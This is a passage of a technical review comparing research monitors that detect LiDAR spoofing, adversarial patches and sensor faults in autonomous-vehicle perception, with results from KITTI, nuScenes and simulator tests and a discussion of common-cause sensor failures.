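$$g = \frac{N_{\text{behind}}}{N_{\text{in front}} + N_{\text{inside}} + N_{\text{behind}}}.$$

Suppose 2,000 beams are directed at a fake car made of 200 points. If the other 1,800 beams all end behind the box, $g$ is 0.9, whereas for a real car it is close to 0. Points on the road can give some real and fake cars similar values. CARLO therefore uses $g$ to classify the clear cases and computes $f$ only for the doubtful ones, which reduces the average time to 8.5 milliseconds per car.

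CARLO detected about 95% of the fake cars and cut the attack's average success rate to 5.5%. At least 99.5% of its alarms were correct, but this precision, unlike a false alarm rate, depends on how many fakes the test contains. With one fake car in every scan and ten scans a second, 99.5% precision would mean a false alarm about every 20 seconds. The real cars that CARLO rejected were all at least 40 metres away, and Sun and colleagues argue that cars at that distance do not affect immediate driving. This is reasonable in a city, but at 100 km/h a vehicle covers 40 metres in 1.4 seconds.

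Sun and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows about CARLO and tries to make the detector draw a smaller box, which would lower $f$. The attempt failed, but this attacker could only move the fake points as a group, which hardly changes the box's size. An attacker who could place each point separately might do better.

Partial occlusion should cause few errors in CARLO. When a van hides half of a car, the beams aimed at the hidden half stop at the van, so the cubes behind the van are not free. The van's points also add to $N_{\text{in front}}$, and both scores stay low. It also makes no difference whether the car appeared in earlier scans, because CARLO uses only the current one.

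*Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020) points out that CARLO relies on the large box and dense points of a vehicle and does not work for pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists are also easier to fake than vehicles. In KITTI, a pedestrian has 206 points on average, about as many as an attacker can spoof.

### Shadows behind real and fake objects

An object that blocks laser light leaves an area behind it with no LiDAR points, which Hau and colleagues call a 3D shadow. They examined 120 KITTI scenes by hand and found shadows behind 597 of 607 objects. Shadow-Catcher, their monitor, predicts where the shadow of each detected object should fall and checks that the area is empty.

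It works on a bird's-eye view of the point cloud. The software draws a line from the LiDAR through each corner of the object's box, and the two outermost lines mark the sides of the shadow. For a LiDAR at height $H$ and an object of height $h$ whose far edge is at distance $d$, similar triangles give the shadow's length:

$$l = d\,\frac{h}{H-h}.$$

If the LiDAR is 1.8 metres above the road, a car 1.5 metres high whose far edge is 10 metres away has a shadow 50 metres long. A child 1.2 metres tall at the same distance has a shadow 20 metres long. The formula does not apply to objects at least as tall as the LiDAR, such as lorries, whose shadows extend to the limit of the sensor's range.

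Even a real object's shadow may contain a few stray points, because boxes never fit perfectly. Shadow-Catcher gives the points exponentially decaying weights to reduce the influence of these strays. If the weighted score is still abnormal, a second classifier uses the density of the points to determine whether the object is fake or whether an attacker has put false points into a real object's shadow to make that object look fake.

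A fake object casts a kind of shadow because the LiDAR keeps only the strongest return from each beam. Every false point replaces a real one further away, so 200 false points make 200 holes in the scene behind them. Between 5 and 10 metres away, KITTI's LiDAR measures about 860 points on a patch of road two metres square, so most of the road remains visible behind the fake object. Between 15 and 20 metres, the same patch has fewer than 200 points, and the attacker could erase them all. Hau and colleagues therefore put the monitor's effective range at 10 metres and expect denser LiDARs to extend it.

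On KITTI, Shadow-Catcher detected abnormal shadows with over 94% accuracy for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists alike. It distinguished fake objects from tampered shadows with 96% accuracy. Processing each object took 3 to 21 milliseconds.

Partial occlusion is harder for Shadow-Catcher than for CARLO, because Shadow-Catcher checks the space behind the object. The ten objects without a clear shadow included four of the 45 pedestrians. Hau and colleagues give the example of a person standing in front of a vehicle. The vehicle's points fall where the person's shadow should be, so the monitor could reject a real pedestrian. The sample of pedestrians is small, but the problem matters because people often step into the road between parked cars.

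### Finding a hidden object from its shadow

Both monitors start from a box, so neither can check an object that the detector missed. In *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2022), Hau, Demetriou and Lupu searched for shadows first instead.

Their software divides a thin layer at ground level in front of the vehicle, 10 metres wide and 30 metres long, into 30 cm cubes. It groups neighbouring empty cubes into shadows with DBSCAN, a standard algorithm that clusters nearby items. It then collects the LiDAR points between the sensor and each shadow, since whatever cast the shadow must be there. It sets aside points inside the boxes of detected objects, groups the rest into unidentified obstacles and draws a box around each obstacle.

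The second step should prevent some false alarms. A puddle that reflects the laser away also leaves empty cubes, but if nothing stands between the puddle and the LiDAR, there are no points to form an obstacle.

In 7,480 KITTI scenes, the method matched shadows to 10,259 of 10,426 labelled objects (98.4%). Most of the objects it missed were near the edge of the search area, and their shadows fell outside it. The false alarm rate was 11.9%, but this seems to overstate the errors, since many of the "false" obstacles were road dividers and traffic lights, which KITTI does not label but a vehicle should also avoid. The estimated distance to an object's nearest edge was wrong by 1.8 metres on average.

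In these tests, Hau and colleagues simulated a hiding attack only by deleting an object's label, assuming that a real attack would leave the shadow intact. The 98.4% therefore measures how often a real object has a usable shadow, which is also relevant to objects missed without an attack. The software took 36.5 seconds per scene, long enough for KITTI's LiDAR to complete 365 scans.

### Comparing objects with a forecast

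Checks based on shadows and free space use a single scan. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) also uses earlier scans. In its monitor, 3D-TC2, a network called MotionNet forecasts a bird's-eye map of the present from the previous 20 scans. It labels each cell of the map as vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian, other object or background. An ordinary detector finds objects in the current scan.

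The software lays each detected box over the map and finds the most common class among the cells inside it. If that class differs from the detector's, the monitor raises an alarm. The box around a fake car that has just appeared on an empty road covers cells marked as background, so it triggers the alarm.

You et al. tested 3D-TC2 by inserting a fake object about 8 metres ahead of the vehicle in 362 scans from nuScenes. 3D-TC2 caught over 98% of the fake cars that the detector had accepted as real, both with PointPillars and with SECOND. It caught only 57% of the fake pedestrians with PointPillars and 47% with SECOND. For fake cyclists, it caught 95% with PointPillars and 46% with SECOND.

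They blame the poor results on MotionNet, which correctly classifies about 77% of pedestrians and 19% of cyclists. This low accuracy probably explains false alarms better than misses, because a forecast of empty road should contain no pedestrian, however poorly the network recognises them. In normal scans, MotionNet marked at most 10% of the cells in cyclists' boxes as bicycle. The majority rule would therefore reject most real cyclists along with the fake ones, which makes the 95% less impressive.

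Each fake object also lasted only one scan, so a vehicle might ignore it anyway. Longer attacks could make the fake object appear in the forecast, but You et al. left these to future work.

3D-TC2 has trouble distinguishing a car that comes out from behind a lorry from a fake one. The car has no earlier detections, so the forecast contains background where the detector correctly reports a car. The monitor would then flag the detection as suspect when it matters most for planning.

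### Following points instead of boxes

A badly fitted bounding box can make a comparison unreliable even when the sensor data are sound. *ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) avoids boxes and checks whether groups of LiDAR points also appear in earlier frames.

ADoPT first estimates scene flow, the 3D movement of every point between two scans. It fits a small network to each pair of scans while the vehicle drives, by minimising

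$$L = L_{\text{Chamfer}} + 2L_{\text{coherence}}.$$

The Chamfer term adds up the squared distance from each point to the nearest point in the other scan, in both directions, so it is small when the old points, once moved, land on the new ones. On its own, this term lets a fake object attract old points from real objects nearby, which would give the fake a false history. The coherence term prevents this by penalising different movements within one cluster:

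$$L_{\text{coherence}} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}\,\lVert v_i - v_j\rVert^2.$$

Here $v_i$ is the movement of point $i$, $N$ is the number of clustered points, and $M_{ij}$ is 1 if points $i$ and $j$ belong to the same cluster and 0 otherwise.

The software moves the points from ten earlier scans to where they should be now and overlays them on the new scan. It clusters the combined points with DBSCAN and deletes every cluster that contains an old point, leaving only clusters made up entirely of new points. A score based on these clusters averaged 4.3 in normal scans and 35.3 in attacked ones, so a threshold of 15 separates most of them. The plain Chamfer distance barely differed between the two, with averages of 0.11 and 0.13.

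Cho and colleagues tested ADoPT on nuScenes against CARLO and 3D-TC2. Dense attacks used up to 200 false points and sparse ones up to 64:

| Rate | ADoPT | CARLO | 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 3D-TC2 with SECOND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense attacks: fake cars detected | 97.2% | 48.0% | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| Dense attacks: fake cyclists detected | 98.3% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 45.8% |
| Dense attacks: fake pedestrians detected | 95.2% | 48.0% | 56.9% | 47.5% |
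| Dense attacks: false alarms | 4.5% | 47.2% | 20.7% | 19.6% |
| Sparse attacks: fake cars detected | 85.4% | 54.4% | 53.5% | 84.2% |
| Sparse attacks: false alarms | 9.3% | 47.9% | 16.6% | 16.3% |

CARLO did barely better than chance, far below the 95% that Sun and colleagues reported. Differences between the two tests may explain much of the gap. The nuScenes LiDAR has 32 beams instead of KITTI's 64, and Cho and colleagues counted whole scans, so a single wrongly rejected car turned a normal scan into a false alarm.

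ADoPT would perform worse on the road than in its reported results, because Cho and colleagues tuned the clustering separately for each attack. They required at least 17 points per cluster and used a distance setting of 0.25 for dense attacks, compared with 9 points and 0.75 for sparse ones. On the road, the type of attack isn't known in advance, and running both versions side by side could raise the false alarm rate to almost 14%. Even the 4.5% rate means a false alarm about every two seconds at ten scans a second.

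ADoPT is also slow. It takes 2.1 seconds, and in that time a car at 50 km/h travels 29 metres, far past a fake object 8 metres ahead. A coarser version takes 0.7 seconds and keeps about 87% of the accuracy.

The ten earlier scans help with real objects that appear suddenly, provided that the LiDAR measured them within the last second. An object that it has never measured has no history. When a car crosses from behind a lorry at 36 km/h, only about a metre more of it comes into view with each scan. The first strip may set off an alarm, but later points join a cluster that contains earlier ones. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van is narrower and may be fully visible within a few scans, so any alarm should be brief.

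Most of ADoPT's misses were fake objects that touched real ones and merged with their clusters. Cho and colleagues consider these misses harmless because the vehicle has to avoid the real object anyway. This is true if the fake object only makes the real one a little larger, but an attacker can use the same weakness to make an object appear in the wrong place.

### How a person moves and how a car moves

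All of the checks so far can miss a wrong class. If an attacker makes a camera detector label a car as a person, the car is still a solid object in the right place, and its track is unbroken. *That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, presents PercepGuard, which is designed to detect this attack by checking whether an object moves as its class should.

A tracker describes each object by a sequence of boxes $b_i = (x_i, y_i, h_i, w_i)$, which give its centre, height and width in the image. PercepGuard feeds them one at a time to an LSTM network:

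$$g_i = R(b_i,\, g_{i-1}), \qquad c' = \arg\max C(g_i).$$

The list of numbers $g_i$ summarises the movement so far, and $C$ turns it into a confidence for each class. The monitor raises an alarm if the most likely class $c'$ differs from the detector's class. The network never receives the image, so an attacker can affect it only by changing the shape or position of the boxes.

Man and colleagues trained the network on BDD100K, a set of American dashcam videos, with bikes, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks as the classes. On normal test data, the network raised a false alarm for 5% of tracked objects, so a street with 20 of them would produce one false alarm on average. They also found that five frames are enough for a decision, or 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But their test videos had five frames a second, so five frames covered nearly a second of movement. Objects move far less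 between frames at 30 frames a second, so the network might need more frames.

The attacks used adversarial patches, patterns calculated to make a detector report a car as a person. An adaptive attacker also shaped the patch to produce boxes that move like a person's:

| Attack | Data | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not adaptive, patches of 20 to 60 pixels | BDD100K | 99.6% to 100% |
| Adaptive, 20-pixel patch | BDD100K | 98.7% |
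| Adaptive, 40-pixel patch | BDD100K | 90.3% |
| Adaptive, 60-pixel patch | BDD100K | 85.7% |
| Adaptive, over half of the image | BDD100K | 42.4% |
| Adaptive, 60-pixel patch, monitor also uses speeds | Simulator | 99.4% |
| The same, with a false speed for the vehicle itself | Simulator | 85.3% |
| The same, with false relative speeds as well | Simulator | 72.7% |

The speeds help because a person cannot stay 10 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 40 mph. The 85.7% and 99.4% figures come from different data, so the rise between them does not isolate this benefit. Man and colleagues do not report the simulator result without speeds.

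They also mounted a 40-inch screen on the back of a truck and followed it with a camera. Another version of the test used a projector. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 successful attacks. It missed two in which both vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a normal speed for a pedestrian.

PercepGuard can raise a false alarm when someone rides an electric scooter, because the detector may correctly report a person while the network classifies the movement as a bike's. Someone pushing a bicycle across the road, like the pedestrian in Tempe, could cause the opposite mismatch by looking like a bicycle but moving at walking speed. Man and colleagues suggest grouping classes by danger, with cars, buses and trucks in one group and pedestrians and bikes in another. This would prevent the scooter alarm while still letting the monitor tell a car from a person. They also recommend reporting a mismatch to the planner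 as an anomaly, not as an instruction to ignore the object, which is surely right because the person on the scooter is real.

### Image features that continue without their box

PercepGuard cannot check an object that the detector no longer reports, because there are no boxes to follow. *Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry* (Xu, Deng and Zhang, ICRA 2025) presents a camera method that can check such objects. Visual odometry estimates a camera's movement from how distinctive image points, such as corners, shift between frames.

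The software finds such points inside an object's box and works out their 3D positions from two successive frames. It moves them according to the object's motion relative to the vehicle and projects them into the next image. The score is the average distance between these projected points and the nearest matching points that the camera recorded.

A low score means that the object is still there and moving as expected. If the score is low but the detector stops reporting the object, the monitor classes it as hidden from view. If the detector instead changes the object's class, the monitor reports a misclassification. Xu and colleagues apply a similar comparison to the whole image to detect false data about the vehicle's own movement. In their method, a high score triggers the alarm.

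In the CARLA simulator, the method detected 99.5% of attacks of four types, each within 100 milliseconds, but it detected none in fog. PercepGuard, which Xu and colleagues tested for comparison, also detected none in fog, because the object detector's boxes flickered. The new method raised false alarms on highways, where high speed left fewer stable points to follow, but Xu and colleagues do not report how many. They simulated the attacks by changing messages inside the driving software, which left the camera images untouched, whereas real glare or a laser would also damage the image points. In a smaller trial with a ground robot and printed patches, the scores again stayed low enough to reveal the attacks.

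Partial occlusion should not cause a false alarm. If a pedestrian walks behind a van, the box disappears, but so do the pedestrian's image points, and the score rises. A harmless change of class is more likely to cause one. A detector may label a distant vehicle a car and correct the label to truck as the vehicle approaches, which exactly matches the rule for a misclassification. The rule also misses objects whose class is wrong from the first frame, an error PercepGuard could detect.

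### Overlapping cameras and successive frames

Most of these monitors need a list of objects, which end-to-end driving networks do not produce. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) built a detector for such networks that uses only camera images. They first showed that the networks can be fragile. Transfuser, for example, scored 100 out of 100 on a simulated route in CARLA, but 0.13 when a simulated acoustic attack blurred every image.

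AD² takes the current and previous images from three cameras with overlapping views. A convolutional network reduces each image to 64 numbers. A transformer, which is a network that relates all of its inputs to one another, then compares these numbers across cameras, and a second transformer compares them across the two times. AD² outputs one of four classes: normal, acoustic blur, digitally added ghost objects, or the coloured strips caused by electromagnetic interference.

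Sahu and colleagues trained it on 11,210 samples from one CARLA route and tested it on 4,450 from another, all of which it classified correctly. CyberDet, an existing detector with about 20 times as many parameters, reached 98.1%. A method that looked only for unusual images detected the blur but not the ghost objects or the strips.

AD² got its perfect score on the same three attacks it was trained on, so it may have learned to recognise coloured strips rather than what makes camera images consistent. Sahu and colleagues did not test it on attacks absent from its training data or against an attacker who knew about the detector. It raised no false alarms on 1,780 normal samples, but by the statistical rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3/1,780, or 0.17%. At 20 frames a second, that would mean a false alarm about every 30 seconds.

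AD² should easily handle an object's first appearance, since little changes in the twentieth of a second between two frames, and the test route had dense traffic. A raindrop on one lens would be harder because it blurs part of one camera's view and leaves the other cameras' views sharp, which AD² could mistake for the acoustic attack.

### Two models and one image

Agreement can also come from two models that process the same image. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, published in August 2026, compares an object detector, which draws boxes, with a segmentation model, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. A box and an outline match if they overlap by at least half and have the same class. With $m$ matches among $N_{\text{det}}$ boxes and $N_{\text{seg}}$ outlines, the consistency score is the harmonic mean of the two matched shares, which simplifies to

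$$C = \frac{2m}{N_{\text{det}}+N_{\text{seg}}}.$$

With ten boxes, eight outlines and seven matches, $C$ is 14/18, or 0.78. The monitor raises an alarm when $C$ falls below a threshold. The threshold is a compromise, since a value of 0.75 would cause false alarms on clean images and a value of 0.2 would miss attacks.

The experiments used 1,000 images from BDD100K and changed each pixel by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels. Across 30 pairs of models, the AUROC was always above 0.85 and reached 0.999 for the best pairs. The models in the best pairs had similar designs. The attack disrupted both models but made them report different false objects in different places, even though similar models might be expected to make the same mistakes.

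An adaptive attacker tried to fool both models and make their outputs agree. For one pair of models, the average agreement score was 0.91 on clean images, 0.1 or lower when the attack targeted a single model, and 0.52 under the adaptive attack. The AUROC was still 0.95 against the strongest version of the attack, so agreement is hard to fake when an attack disturbs the whole image.

An attack that hides only one object, however, may barely lower $C$. Suppose both models find the same ten objects, and an attacker then makes the detector miss one pedestrian. Nine matches remain among nine boxes and ten outlines, so $C$ is 18/19, or 0.95, which is higher than the average for clean images. The paper reports that the method also detected a physical patch aimed at traffic signs, but a score for the whole image will be weakest on busy streets, where each object affects the score least.

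The same dilution keeps the scooter from triggering a false alarm here. One model may label its user a pedestrian and the other a rider, which counts as a mismatch even though both detected the person. If the models agree on the other nine objects, $C$ falls only to 0.9. A monitor that checked each object separately would detect the missing pedestrian, but it would also raise an alarm for every scooter user the models labeled differently.

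## Detecting faults and missed objects when nobody is attacking

Researchers tested most of the monitors described so far against an attacker, who chooses where and when an error occurs. Without an attacker, errors have physical causes. Detectors more often miss objects that are far away, partly hidden or surrounded by fog, and sensors get worse as lenses get scratched and brackets loosen. These causes don't adapt to the monitor, so engineers can measure its detection rate on errors from ordinary driving and expect roughly the same rate later on similar roads in similar weather.

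In one respect, ordinary causes of error are harder to deal with than attacks, because low sun or heavy snow can degrade two sensors at once. An attacker needs extra skill and equipment to deceive both.

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) simulated a vehicle crossing a junction without traffic lights and altered the information that perception passed to the planning software. Missed detections multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, more than any other error they tested, while phantom objects multiplied them by 2.2. Missed or phantom detections of the first car in the cross traffic raised the odds sixfold, but the same errors about the third car lowered them. The exact figures apply only to that junction, but a monitor needs to account for where a missed object is.

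### Detections that come and go

A detector may find a car in one frame, lose it in the next and find it again, even though the image has hardly changed. In *Failing to Learn*, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017) used such gaps to find missed objects in unlabelled camera recordings. They did not look for false detections, because test drivers readily notice those when the car brakes or swerves for no reason.

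Their system finds suspected misses in two ways. It tracks each detected car through later frames and flags the tracked box if no new detection overlaps it by at least half. It also compares the images in a stereo pair, shifting each detection in the right image by the median disparity inside its box and looking for a matching detection in the left image. If there is none, it flags the shifted box.

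Many suspects are false alarms, because the tracker can follow the same car twice, disparity is unreliable for small objects, and a car in the right camera's view may be hidden from the left camera. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, therefore classifies each suspect as real or false using 11 numbers. Five describe the position, size and confidence of the suspect's box. The other six are the number, typical overlap and typical confidence of the detections around it, and the same three measures for the other tracked or shifted boxes around it. Tracked boxes also have a twelfth number, the length of the track.

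Ramanagopal and colleagues trained the whole system on images from a game engine. For the tracker and the classifier they made a new dataset of 80,655 stereo pairs in 104 sequences, using 12 sequences for training and 92 for testing. They then applied the system to KITTI without retraining it. The table gives the average precision there, both when the system treated every suspect as a real miss and when the classifier judged them:

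| Detector | Tracking, every suspect | Tracking, classifier | Stereo, every suspect | Stereo, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| RRC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

The best figure, 0.94, measures how well the classifier sorted the suspects. It is not a 94% detection rate, because it leaves out missed cars that never became suspects. The F1 score, which combines the share of real cars found with the share of detections that are correct, is a better guide to the practical benefit. Adding the recovered cars to RRC's detections raised the F1 score from 84.0% to 87.5%, a useful but modest gain.

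Tracking and stereo predicted mostly different errors. For RRC on KITTI, tracking predicted 1,335 errors and stereo predicted 1,509, with only 493 in common. But both methods depend on the detector finding the car at least once, either in an earlier frame or in the other camera's image. If fog hides a car from both cameras in every frame, neither method has an inconsistency to detect. A car that pulls out of a driveway may also go undetected until it is too late to avoid a collision.

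The system also mapped its predicted errors on recordings from Oxford. Several intersections had about twice the error rate of others that looked similar. Since errors can cluster by location like this without an attacker, a company could collect more training images at those intersections, even if it never ran the monitor in a moving car.

### Injecting faults into a working system

Some faults are too rare to collect in ordinary driving, so engineers create them. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) did this with Baidu Apollo, a driving system that fuses camera and LiDAR data. Their tool, FADE, runs each simulated scenario with and without a sensor fault. It attributes a safety violation to the fault only if the vehicle drove safely in the fault-free run. Violations include collisions, running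 a red light, blocking other traffic and failing to reach the destination.

They modelled 16 camera faults and eight LiDAR faults, and tested each in 100 scenarios. A search algorithm varied the details of each fault, such as the angle of a turned sensor, to find harmful versions. Three kinds of fault affect both sensors and allow a direct comparison:

| Fault | Violations per 100 scenarios, camera | Violations per 100 scenarios, LiDAR |
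|---|---|---|
| Sensor turned | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor displaced | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |

Among the other camera faults, mist on the lens caused almost no violations (0.2), rain caused 10.2 and a broken lens caused 34.2. Even the mildest LiDAR fault, noise from a faulty circuit, caused 51 violations. Tian and colleagues attribute the difference to Apollo's reliance on LiDAR for the position and distance of obstacles. Because the algorithm searched for harmful versions of each fault, these figures show how badly a fault can affect the vehicle, not how often it would do so on the road.

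The researchers also tried to recreate some of the violations with a real vehicle running Apollo, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. On average, 60% of the violations from a covered lens happened again, as did 82% of those from a turned LiDAR.

A turned camera led to almost no violations, which is good for safety but makes the fault harder to notice and repair. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* that fusion can mask a sensor's degradation without identifying the faulty sensor. A vehicle could drive for weeks with a turned camera and then have no sound backup when its LiDAR fails. A monitor that compares the two sensors' data before fusion could reveal the fault while it is still harmless.

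Some faults produce no disagreement between sensors. In the Apollo tests, a shift in the camera's colour balance made the software read green traffic lights as red and yellow ones as green. LiDAR doesn't measure colour, so its data could not contradict the camera's.

### A poster that looked like a truck

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system of the same name from Clausthal University of Technology in Germany, which can stop the car when its sensors disagree. The team installed it in a Volkswagen ID.3 with cameras and LiDARs on the roof. The system's Function Monitor compares the object lists from two networks, one using camera images and the other LiDAR data.

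Comparing the full lists would cause constant alarms, because the sensors have different ranges and fields of view. The monitor therefore calculates a Safe Zone around the car from its speed, steering angle, braking distance and size, and ignores objects outside it. It compares the class, distance and box dimensions of each object inside the zone, and raises an alarm if the differences exceed limits derived from a hazard analysis.

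In a parking lot test, the researchers stuck a poster of a car on a box and placed the box in the ID.3's path. The camera network classified the poster as a truck. The LiDAR recorded a few points on the box, but its network did not assign them to any vehicle class. When the poster entered the Safe Zone, the monitor detected the mismatch and triggered an emergency stop.

The alarm was justified, and both networks were wrong. The camera network reported a truck that wasn't there, while the LiDAR network missed a box on the road. If the software had deleted the truck to match the LiDAR network's list, the car might have driven into the box. The mismatch showed only that at least one list was wrong.

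The full design calls for several networks that take a majority vote, and the software excludes any network that disagrees with the others. Two networks that disagree cannot form a majority, so stopping was sensible here. A third network would break the tie, but two networks with the same weakness could outvote the correct one.

The Cage also has an Anomaly Monitor, which uses autoencoders and similar networks to look for unfamiliar scenes, much as SelfOracle does. It stopped the car for a person lying on the road, a posture missing from the training data. After the researchers retrained the perception network on a recording of that scene, the network recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. The result after retraining shows that the scene had become familiar, but not that the network would recognise other people lying in other places.

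In the planned system, an anomaly would switch the car to simpler software without neural networks. This software clusters LiDAR points and fits shapes to the clusters, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. It might well have reported the box as an obstacle, but the researchers have not yet tested the switch. Aslam and colleagues describe their evaluation as qualitative and give no detection or false alarm rates, so the poster test shows how the monitor works but provides little evidence of its reliability.

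### Working out which part has failed

The emergency stop required only fault detection. Repairing the car or continuing to drive also requires isolation, which means identifying the failed component.

If a miscalibrated LiDAR is turned one degree to the left, its points shift relative to the camera image almost exactly as they would if the camera were turned one degree to the right. Comparing the two sensors can detect the shift but cannot show which sensor moved. This matters because in the Apollo tests a turned LiDAR caused violations in nearly every scenario, while a turned camera caused them in almost none. *FlowCalib* (2026) similarly reports that the performance of object detectors drops mainly when the LiDAR is miscalibrated.

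*Cal or No Cal?* (2025) detects LiDAR and camera miscalibration fast enough to run continuously and trigger recalibration. It did not catch every error in the camera's internal values, such as the focal length. *FlowCalib* uses scene flow, as ADoPT does, but to check how the LiDAR is aligned with the vehicle. When a car drives one metre straight ahead, stationary points should move one metre straight back in the LiDAR's coordinates. If the LiDAR has turned by one degree, they also drift about 1.7 centimetres sideways. The check doesn't use the camera, so a drift points to the LiDAR's mounting.

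*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) presents a more general method. For each possible fault, the software predicts what the results of a set of tests would be if that fault were present, then compares the predictions with the actual results. The tests measure properties such as image sharpness and the number of distinctive points in the image.

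The software gives each fault $\delta_i$ a weight $w_i$, its current probability. After a control input $u$, such as a turn, and a test result $r$, it updates the weight with Bayes' rule:

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,p(r\mid u,\delta_i)}{\sum_j w_j\,p(r\mid u,\delta_j)}.$$

Suppose a car suddenly detects few distinctive points in its camera images, and the cause is equally likely to be a dirty lens or a dark tunnel. Dirt stays in the same place in the image while the car moves, so a test for stationary points might give a high result with a probability of 0.8 if the lens is dirty and 0.1 if the car is in a tunnel. One high result would then raise the probability of a dirty lens from 0.5 to 0.4/0.45, or about 0.89. If each result were equally likely with either cause, repeating the test would leave the probability at 0.5.

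Some movements make faults easier to tell apart. The framework scores each control input by the amount of information it should reveal about fault $i$:

$$\text{EI}(u\mid\delta_i)=D_{\text{KL}}\big[p(r\mid u,\delta_i)\,\|\,p_{\text{healthy}}(r)\big]+\sum_{j\neq i}D_{\text{KL}}\big[p(r\mid u,\delta_i)\,\|\,p(r\mid u,\delta_j)\big].$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ. The term before the plus sign is large if the fault gives results unlike those of a healthy system, which makes the fault easy to detect. The sum is large if the results also differ from those of other faults, which makes the fault easy to isolate. The active version of the method steers the vehicle to increase this score, minus a penalty for straying too far from the planned path.

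Han and colleagues tested the method on a simulated spacecraft photographing an asteroid, with three kinds of fault. Every method they tried, including simple thresholds, correctly identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds, but only the active version correctly identified mild ones.

A car in traffic can't turn as freely to diagnose a fault, so the benefit on roads may be smaller. The method also assumes that only one fault is present at a time. Possenti and colleagues list several combinations that break this assumption, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture or a misaligned sensor in fog. The software would then divide probability among single faults, and could identify one while missing the other.

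### When both sensors miss the same object

A comparison of object lists cannot reveal a pedestrian whom the camera and the LiDAR both miss, so its value depends on how often the two sensors fail together. Let each miss a share $p$ of pedestrians. If their errors are independent, both miss a share $p^2$. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give an approximation for errors with a correlation of $\rho$, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that the two always fail together:

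$$p_{\text{both}} \approx \rho\,p + p^2.$$

With $p$ = 0.1%, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation of errors | Pedestrians missed by both sensors | Improvement over one sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 times |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 91 times |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 | 9.9 times |
| 0.6 | 1 in 1,700 | 1.7 times |

A correlation of only 0.01 between the sensors' errors removes most of the benefit, and weather alone can produce more than that. Suppose each sensor misses 0.1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 10% in fog, that 1% of pedestrians appear in fog, and that the sensors err independently within each kind of weather. Each sensor then misses about 0.2% of pedestrians overall. If their errors were also independent overall, both would miss about 4 pedestrians in a million. Instead, both miss 101 in a million, 25 times as many. The correlation is about 0.05, although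 the sensors share no parts or software. Engineers call failures with a shared cause, such as fog, common-cause failures.

Fog also makes comparing the camera with the LiDAR a less reliable way to detect errors. In clear weather, the LiDAR misses only one in 1,000 of the pedestrians the camera misses, so a disagreement almost always reveals the camera's error. In fog, the LiDAR misses one in ten of the pedestrians the camera misses. A monitor should therefore treat the sensors' agreement that the road is empty as weaker evidence in fog.

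Gottschalk and colleagues measured how strongly the errors of two neural networks are correlated on simple image tasks. When both networks learned to recognise handwritten letters from the same training images, their errors had a correlation of 0.71. Using separate training images lowered it to 0.58, while using a different network design made almost no difference. Showing the networks different views of 3D digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more, but performance was still worse than it would be with independent errors.

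The authors acknowledge that these experiments provide little evidence about the correlation between a real camera and a real LiDAR. It is probably lower than 0.58 because the two sensors work on different physical principles. But in the Apollo tests, strong light was a common cause of failure. It overexposes the camera and saturates the LiDAR, so the fusion software cannot replace the missing data from either sensor. When Tian and colleagues shone a powerful flashlight at both sensors of the real vehicle, 92% of the simulated violations occurred again, the highest share in their physical tests.

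Engineers cannot easily prove that a correlation is low enough to ignore. According to Gottschalk and colleagues, this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, which they estimate would need 1.5 trillion labelled images at best. It is more practical to look for known common causes, such as fog, glare, a shared power supply or a shared calibration, and add a source of evidence that they don't affect, which for fog and glare could be radar.

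### Signals from inside the detector

The detector's activations are another source of evidence. These are the intermediate numbers that each layer of a neural network computes as it processes a scan, and later layers use them to produce the list of objects. It may be possible to recognize a difficult scene from these numbers even when the list looks normal. Their advantage over comparing object lists, and over the tracks in *Failing to Learn*, is that they are available even if no sensor has ever detected the missing object.

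*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes such a monitor for CenterPoint, a LiDAR detector. The activations in one layer form up to 256 maps of the scene, called channels. TRIM reduces each channel to five numbers: its mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. The best version does this for two early layers, which gives 1,920 numbers per scan. A small network then takes the numbers from four successive scans, covering 1.5 seconds, and estimates the probability that CenterPoint has missed an object in the latest scan.

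For training and testing, the researchers labelled a nuScenes scan as an error if CenterPoint missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. A detection more than 3 metres from the object counted as a miss. Of the 6,019 test scans, 918 (15%) were labelled as errors.

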